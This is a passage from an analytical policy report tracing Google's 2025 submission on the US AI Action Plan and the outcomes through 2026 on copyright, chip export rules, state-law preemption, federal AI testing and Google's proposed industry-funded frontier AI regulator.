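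Google wanted to keep fair use, which was already law, and did not ask for an exemption. It also praised data-mining exceptions, which American law does not have, so the signatories of the Hollywood open letter may have read this as a request for one. They also denied that access to films and music is a matter of national security, but OpenAI had made that argument, not Google. TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump* wrongly attributes a similar claim to Google. CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* quotes a stronger charge from the letter, that the companies wanted the government to remove "all legal protections" for copyright in AI training. Nothing in Google's submission supports this.

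The signatories had a better case on the practical effect. If training is fair use, a developer can copy a film that is openly available online without paying its owner, much as if it had an exemption. But when they wrote that the law requires AI companies to negotiate licences, they assumed the answer to the question before the courts. Google and the entertainers both asked the administration to uphold existing law, but they disagreed about what that law was.

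Not all of the letter's supporters opposed AI. The actress Natasha Lyonne, who led the group, had co-founded the AI film studio Asteria. No Film School's *400+ Hollywood Filmmakers Fight Back Against AI Copyright Rules* describes Asteria as one of the companies "leading the charge". Staff of another AI company, Moonvalley, also signed. An AI studio that pays for its training material would benefit if Google and OpenAI had to pay too.

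### Newspapers and publishers

On 17 March, newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, the second-largest newspaper publisher in the United States, ran an editorial against what they called OpenAI's and Google's "self-serving proposals". An Alden spokesperson told Axios that more than 60 dailies would print it the next day. The newspapers accused the companies of seeking a "license to steal", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Wants ‘License to Steal’ Copyrighted Material in Plea to Trump*. Axios explains that such editorials typically come from the leadership of Alden's two newspaper groups, so fewer editors had reached this view independently than the number of papers would imply. Alden was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

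The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents over 2,200 American publishers, made the publishers' case in more detail in its own *Response to the National Science Foundation*. Like Google, it thought copyright law needed no revision and that courts should settle the disputes. But it held that AI companies should pay for what they use, and compared unpaid training to expecting cloud companies to supply computing power for free. It counted more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals and listed Google among the buyers. These deals weaken Google's argument that negotiations are too slow and unpredictable, at least where the copyright owner is a large company with an archive to license.

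The alliance also rejected opt-outs. It said that AI developers do not respect the technical signals owners use to reserve their rights, and that small publishers cannot monitor every crawler. OpenAI opposed the same European opt-out rule as the publishers, but for the opposite reason, because it feared that owners would withhold too much.

CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025) overstates what the companies wanted when it reports that both endorsed the "codification" of a right to train on public data. Google did not ask Congress for such a law. The article also mentions a lawsuit relevant to Google's claim that training has no significant effect on rightsholders. Chegg, an education company, sued Google in February, saying that the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results were reducing its traffic and revenue. The suit was about what Google's AI produces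 rather than how Google trained it, but rightsholders worry about the two together.

### Sag's case for fair use

Google's view of fair use had some academic support. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, urged the administration to affirm that training is generally fair use. Sag argued that American courts have long allowed copying that does not pass on the original expression to readers, such as to detect plagiarism or search digital libraries. On this view, training belongs in the same category because a model mostly learns general patterns from the works.

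Sag also argued that licences could never replace fair use for the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By Sag's generous estimate, the print edition of the New York Times amounts to 1.82 million tokens a week, so the newspaper would need about 158,500 years to produce that many. This shows that no single publisher could supply a frontier model and that making a separate deal with every owner is impractical. It does not rule out collective schemes, such as the compulsory licensing Mowshowitz favoured, modelled on how radio stations license music, although AI Progress fairly objected that paying for billions of works would be much harder to administer. Sag saw a smaller role for licences, as a way to buy high-quality material behind paywalls.

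More than 30 lawsuits over AI training were under way, and Sag thought the developers should win but might not. Sag wrote that if they lost, only Congress, not an agency or the president, could restore the right to train. If that is correct, the executive order Meta wanted would not have protected anyone in court.

Sag warned that a defeat on fair use would drive training abroad. A company could train its model in Japan, Singapore or Israel, where the law is more favourable, and then use it to serve American customers. This danger is more plausible than the one OpenAI described, but it also undercuts OpenAI's argument, because losing fair use at home would not end the race if American companies could train in Japan. Moving would still have been difficult. Of the three countries, only Japan was among the 18 allies in the Diffusion rule, so if that rule had taken effect, a US company would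 have needed permission to train the most powerful class of private model in Singapore or Israel.

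## What became of Google's requests, May 2025 to December 2026

### Exports: from the Diffusion rule to the November 2026 rule

The government never enforced the Diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not mention the burden on US cloud providers, which was Google's main complaint.

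If Google sent the detailed analysis it had promised on the 15 May deadline, it came too late to affect the decision.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained law for another 18 months. The bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case.

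The bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, including its controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restored the licence requirements that had previously applied to several groups of countries and added two new controls that matter to a cloud company:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the bureau thinks buyers there might divert them. Sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.
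- Exporters need a licence for any country if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 high-end chips, at the same conversion rate as the Diffusion rule's country caps.

The second control closes a gap left by the bureau's position, held since 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

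Google should now be able to put 100,000 chips in its own data centres in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one. The Diffusion rule's 7% limit would have allowed this only if Google owned far more chips elsewhere. Google would probably still need a licence if it rented a large part of that capacity to a Chinese company. Google got more than it had asked for on its main complaint, since it had never requested repeal and the new rule favours American companies in five countries.

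The administration was inconsistent on export controls. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. Anthropic had wanted tighter limits on chips for China. But in May 2026, the bureau confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

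Google's smaller requests on exports had mixed results. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommended stronger enforcement, including chip features that reveal location and closer monitoring of countries where smuggling is likely, but did not take up Google's request for faster licensing. It also proposed a programme to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and applications, which fits Google's call for commercial diplomacy. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the programme by late August 2026 but had not publicly chosen any, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

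### Copyright: left to the courts

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It did not mention copyright, although the subject had dominated the comments from individuals. In his launch speech that day, Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book a model learned from, and that they should not have to make a deal with every content provider. IAPP noted the contrast between the speech and the plan.

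Trump's point about deals resembles Google's complaint about long and unpredictable negotiations. But his speech did not change copyright law, and judges had already started to rule on how that law applied to AI.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that AI companies' training was fair use. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books but could not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had shown too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission will often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing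 works.

Both rulings expose weak points in Google's 2025 argument. Google defended training on "publicly available" material, but pirated books are publicly available online too, and under Alsup's ruling it matters how a developer got its copy. Google also said that training has no significant effect on rightsholders. Chhabria treated that as a question of evidence, so other authors might be able to show otherwise.

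On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It agreed with the Delaware judge that Ross Intelligence's training of its legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision gives little indication of how courts would treat Gemini or ChatGPT. It binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and Google's own case is in California. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

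No statute has so far taken fair use away from AI developers, so Google has kept what it asked for. It still lacks legal certainty, because no appeals court has yet ruled on training a generative model.

The plan adopts neither of Google's two other requests about data. It proposes no national privacy law, though commenters had often asked for one, and contains nothing on patent review. The Patent Office later refused more of the patent challenges that Google wanted it to hear.

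### State law: four attempts at preemption

Congress's best chance to override state AI laws came before the plan came out. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version of the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium was much broader than the narrowest version of Google's request, and would have covered state rules on hiring software, for example, as well as rules on frontier models.

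The White House then recommended in the plan that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work, but wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. IAPP thought this was about as far as the administration could go without legislation, but that it was unclear whether the plan would affect any existing funding programme.

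Unlike preemption, withholding money leaves a state's law in force. If Colorado lost a federal grant because of its AI law, companies operating there would still have to obey it.

Trump went further in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, the Wilson Center reports. But the task force had to persuade a judge that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and there was no general federal AI statute.

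In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for the national AI standard Google had wanted. The standard, proposed in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, would preempt some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, public services and their own purchasing.

Congress had not agreed by December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

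- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

None of them would override stronger state laws. If one passed as written, Google could face binding federal rules on top of the state ones, which is nearly the opposite of what it requested in 2025.

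Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Google won the administration's support for preemption but did not get the federal law needed to override state rules.

### Testing: most of the plan, little of the reciprocity

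The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The White House gave CAISI much of the testing work in the AI Action Plan, and this work overlaps with the four tasks Google had proposed for the Commerce Department and NIST.

| Google's proposed task | Nearest recommendation in the plan |
|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluations for major risks | CAISI evaluates frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" developers |
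| Guidelines for responsible scaling and security | Work with developers on protection against hackers and insiders, but nothing on responsible scaling |
| Safety benchmarks and protections | Research on measuring AI, controlling it and making it harder to attack |
| A private industry of evaluators | Guidelines, meetings and test sites, mainly for agencies and researchers |

Google got much of what it asked for on the first and third tasks and less on the others. The White House did not propose requiring developers to submit to tests, which also suited Google.

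CAISI has since published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also published a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center takes these as proof that the government now has a working system for evaluating AI models, but it found no public record of how agencies use the results.

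The plan does not include Google's idea of "home government" testing. The White House wanted allies to copy American export controls and US diplomats to oppose burdensome AI rules abroad, but it did not suggest that countries accept each other's test results. Google had presented cooperation with Washington as a way into foreign markets, but relying on its home government also carries a risk, because the government can keep a model out of those markets. In June 2026, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around the model's safeguards.

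### Did Google's submission influence the plan?

Google could welcome much of the rest of the plan. The White House recommended faster permits for data centres, a stronger grid, retraining for workers and a purchasing system that lets agencies choose among several AI models. IAPP compared the plan with comments from organisations and academics and found that the White House had granted popular requests on energy, AI skills and cooperation between government and industry, among others. IAPP named Google and Amazon among those that had asked for retraining.

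This does not show that Google's comment caused any of it. Many others asked for the same things, including OpenAI and Anthropic on energy, and the administration often wanted them already. Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, seven weeks before Google submitted its comment. Google also knew what the administration wanted to hear, and quoted Vance on its first page. Where Google recommended what the government already planned to do, its comment would match government policy even if no official read it.

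Similarly, Google objected to the Diffusion rule and the administration dropped it, but Morrison Foerster notes that other companies and US allies had protested too. OSTP had also reserved the right to reuse comments without attribution, so the plan's text would not show whether it had borrowed from Google.

Google's submission itself probably changed little, because the requests that succeeded were mostly ones it shared with many others. Requests that few others made are a better test of its influence, since the submission would be a plausible source if the White House had acted on them. The White House did not adopt "test once, run everywhere", tell the Patent Office to stop refusing reviews under *Fintiv* or propose a privacy exemption for public data. Google may still have had influence through meetings or trade groups, and its submission may have strengthened the case of officials who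 already agreed with it.

The Wilson Center's review, which covers events up to 27 August 2026, examines whether the government carried out the plan. Of the 103 recommendations it counted, the administration had produced a public result for seven and partly implemented 54. Work continued on nine, and the reviewers could not verify the other 33. Much of the progress consisted of guidance, funding calls and new programmes. On energy, which Google had called the core constraint, the review found that sites had been selected and funding announced, but it found no completed data centres or additional megawatts that it could attribute to the plan.

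### Google's June 2026 white paper

In its white paper of 25 June 2026, Google asked for a different kind of federal oversight. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which AI companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One model for FARO was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

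The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A company becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. At first, that could mean any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Google thinks this number is a poor measure of risk and wants a test of dangerous capabilities to replace it promptly.
2. The company publishes a safety framework that sets out risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it responds to serious incidents.
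3. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, it attests to FARO that it has followed the framework.
4. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether it really has. The company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor sends FARO a confidential final report.
5. Once FARO has agreed standards for the models themselves, companies could have to submit to audits against those standards.

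The early audits would be purely procedural. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that gives amateurs moderate help with biological weapons. The auditor would check that the company had run its tests and followed its own rule, but not whether the rule was too lax.

It is also unclear how binding the scheme would be. Google wrote of "requirements" and of giving FARO power to enforce safety measures, but Kent Walker described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Even so, Google was somewhat more open to binding rules than in March 2025, when it proposed no binding federal rule for frontier developers. It also wanted Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated content and to pass safety rules for children's use of chatbots.

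Google also softened its position on state law, and its demand for preemption became much vaguer than in 2025. The company wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. Google said new safeguards were needed because AI had recently become more capable in cybersecurity and biology. It may also have concluded that Congress would not preempt state laws without replacing them.

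On copyright, Google still held that training on public web data is fair use, but it worded this more carefully. It now said that fair use applies in the United States and data-mining exceptions apply "abroad", which avoids the confusion in its 2025 wording. It also restored the opt-out for website owners, which its submission had left out, and said it was paying for some specialised non-public content.

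Gondwe (2026), a journalism scholar at the University of Alabama, objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the white paper would have regulated companies help fund FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. Google wanted that board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make it harder to delay a release when the evidence is incomplete. Gondwe proposes giving public-interest members a majority on the board and publishing summaries of the audits.

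Google has a partial answer, because the industry bodies it took as models operate under a government agency that can overrule them. But that power is only useful if the agency knows when to use it, and if audits were confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency should have stepped in. Publishing audit summaries would fix much of this with little burden on the companies, as long as the summaries left out details that would help attackers.

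Gondwe also doubts that an opt-out gives creators a real choice. A large publisher has lawyers and engineers to protect its work, while a freelance journalist may never learn that a developer has used theirs.

Under Google's plan, other countries would also accept FARO's approval automatically, but as Gondwe points out, a regulator focused on cyberattacks and weapons may overlook a model's failures in local languages or a country's dependence on foreign cloud services. The 2025 proposal had a similar weakness, though foreign governments would at least have relied on another government's tests. Under the 2026 version, they would rely on a body that the developers fund and help to run.
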